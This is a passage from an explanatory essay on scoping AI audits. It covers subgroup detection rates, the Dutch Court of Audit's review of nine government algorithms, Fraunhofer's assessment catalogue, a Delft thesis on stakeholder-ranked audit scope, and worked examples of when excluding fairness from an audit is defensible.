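A limit on the difference between groups is a fairness criterion, however, while a minimum detection rate for every group is a performance criterion. If the classifier detects 99% of urgent cases in group A and 91% in group B, it meets the threshold in both, but someone still has to judge whether the eight-point gap is acceptable. If it detects 60% in each, the groups are equal and the classifier is still useless. An auditor who excludes fairness may leave others to judge the gap, but has no good reason to omit each group's detection rate.

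BSI's later work has moved in this direction. Its 2025 paper treats bias as a cybersecurity risk, and heise's *Data quality* reports that a draft BSI catalogue for training data counts adequate coverage of subgroups as part of data quality. BSI's earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, an early result of the AI centre it set up in 2019, already listed bias alongside security, robustness and performance.

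The technical auditor may still need help choosing which groups to compare. Sewandono (2023), in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that software for monitoring AI can compare only groups its users already know about. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to select students for fraud checks. The algorithm disproportionately selected minority students, although ethnicity was not among its inputs, because it relied on details that correlated with minority background, such as whether a student lived with relatives other than their parents. An engineer could easily have tested it by age and course of study and found nothing wrong. Someone who knew how minority students live might have suggested the right comparison.

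### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, found in 2021 that the government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms. It developed one in consultation with government organisations. This single framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). Auditors can also filter its questions by principle, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. Someone interested only in fairness can therefore pick out the relevant answers without a separate audit.

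The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). It chose them for their effect on citizens and businesses, their risk, and the range of techniques and policy fields they represented. Some were simple, such as one that matches traffic fines to licence plates. Others helped decide who received housing benefit or was medically fit to drive.

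Only three of the nine organisations met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely. Six of the nine did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The passport photo algorithm shows why it can help to examine the aspects together. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the program that judges whether a photo is good enough, without agreeing who was responsible for what. The office could not independently check whether the program judged photos correctly, and the court warned that this could lead to discrimination. The office had also failed to assess the consequences for data protection. One weak arrangement with a supplier affected governance, performance, fairness and privacy, but four separate teams might each have reported only a minor problem.

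A purely technical audit would have failed some of these systems, since several also had poor access controls. But the police could have fixed every technical fault the auditor found and still not known whether their forecasts were biased.

The Netherlands Court of Audit selected the algorithms partly for their risk, so the pass rate of three in nine is weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general. The court checked whether organisations had suitable safeguards, and it found that nobody had tested the police forecasts for bias. It did not establish whether the forecasts were biased. An audit also cannot force anyone to act on its findings. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

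Broad audits also cover few systems. By October 2024, the Dutch government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, and about half had not had a proper risk assessment, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). A ministry with dozens of unexamined systems might reasonably begin with a short check of each one before commissioning any full audits. The short check can still include one question about every aspect a full audit would cover.

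### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* is designed for a wide range of AI applications. Its six dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The auditor looks for risks in each dimension and turns general standards into criteria for the particular application.

Those criteria depend on the context. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) contrasts a system that assesses job applications, where fairness is central, with one that inspects car bodies, where it hardly matters. An auditor using this catalogue can still decide that fairness is irrelevant, but has to consider the question first. The white paper's scheme doesn't require this, because it has no column for fairness.

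### Asking the people affected

The Delft thesis offers a way to choose between aspects when an auditor can't cover them all. Sewandono combined questions from 14 audit frameworks into one list under the European Union's seven themes for trustworthy AI. The list has 245 entries, from 80 on technical robustness and safety to 13 on societal and environmental well-being. To shorten it for a particular audit, Sewandono borrowed the materiality assessment from sustainability reporting, in which a company works out which environmental and social topics matter enough to report on. The auditor proceeds as follows:

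1. Find out what the system does, how mature it is and whom it affects.
2. Choose a perspective, such as that of the people whose data the system uses.
3. Ask people from that group to rank the seven themes by importance.
4. Keep the themes that rank highest, and remove any questions that do not fit the system.
5. Put the remaining questions to the client, examine the evidence and report.

The auditor carries out the scoping, because a client could limit the audit to the system's known strengths.

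Sewandono tried the method on Public Eye, which uses cameras to count people at four places in Amsterdam. Crowd managers use the counts to prevent overcrowding, and anyone can look them up before a visit. Sewandono interviewed 20 people at one of the sites. They ranked privacy and transparency highest, followed by fairness, and those three themes became the audit's scope. That cut the list from 245 entries to at most 76. The trial ended without an audit. The city would cooperate only under a contract that let it approve the findings.

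The interviews also revealed problems with the method. Five of the 20 people contradicted themselves about what mattered most, but removing their answers hardly changed the ranking. Accountability ranked near the bottom, perhaps because many people needed it explained. Fairness ranked near the top, but Sewandono thought an auditor who understood the system would consider the risk of bias minimal.

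The ranking also left out technical robustness and safety, which may be more serious. If the cameras undercount people in heavy rain, crowd managers could let a place fill up until someone gets hurt. Visitors worried about being filmed are unlikely to think of this risk. Interviews like these are a good reason to add an aspect to the audit's scope, since they can alert an auditor to concerns that engineers overlook, but they are a poor reason to remove one.

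### When an exclusion is defensible

None of these sources gives general conditions for leaving fairness or ethics out of an audit. The six conditions below are an inference from the evidence above, not an established standard.

1. Start from the harms the system could cause, and only then decide which aspects to examine. Someone independent of the developer should draw up the list of harms.
2. Keep the results for subgroups in the performance audit, with a minimum for each group.
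3. Name every excluded aspect, and state who will cover it and by when, or why nobody needs to.
4. Give every team the same version of the system.
5. After a repair, repeat any test whose result the repair could have changed.
6. Give no overall verdict until every part is complete.

Suppose the hospital first commissions a technical audit of the chest-scan classifier and leaves privacy, fairness and ethics for later. It still needs to cover all three, because the list of harms includes missed scans, leaked records and patients who cannot contest a decision. The technical auditor tests version 3 on the 2,000 urgent patients and finds a detection rate of 75% in group B, compared with 95% in the other group. The hospital therefore learns that the classifier fails in group B before any fairness audit has begun.

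The company retrains the classifier, and version 4 detects 94% of urgent cases in group A and 91% in group B. The test included only 200 patients from group B, so the margin of error is about four points and the true rate could be below the 90% needed to pass. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,100 urgent patients from group B. The auditor should report the uncertainty, and the hospital could compensate by having radiologists read every scan from group B promptly until more data arrive.

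The hospital asks its ethics committee to judge the remaining gap and the use of the classifier as a whole, and hires a laboratory to test version 4 for leaks. Both have to report before the classifier goes into general use. If the laboratory finds a leak and the company retrains again, the technical auditor has to test version 5 on the same patients. Until all this is finished, the hospital can publish what each team has found, but it shouldn't tell patients that the classifier has passed an audit. The exclusion is defensible on these terms, though it saves little work and mainly changes who does it and when.

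The conditions are much easier to meet for an industrial fault detector, such as a camera system that looks for cracks in metal parts. Its images show no people, and it makes no decisions about anyone. The auditor can explain this in one sentence and exclude group fairness and data privacy, and no one else has to cover them. The main potential harm is a cracked part reaching a customer and breaking, so performance and robustness need close attention. Someone must also be accountable for missed cracks, but ordinary risk management can cover that.

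Subgroup results still matter here. Suppose the detector finds 95% of 1,800 cracks in steel parts and 75% of 200 cracks in aluminium ones. The overall rate is again 93%, so an auditor who dropped subgroup results along with fairness would miss the detector's serious weakness on aluminium.

The exclusion also lasts only as long as the use stays the same. If the factory began to set workers' bonuses by how many cracks the detector found in their parts, the detector's errors would affect their pay. Workers who made aluminium parts would seem more careful than they were, because the detector misses more cracks in aluminium. The auditor would then have to add fairness to the audit.
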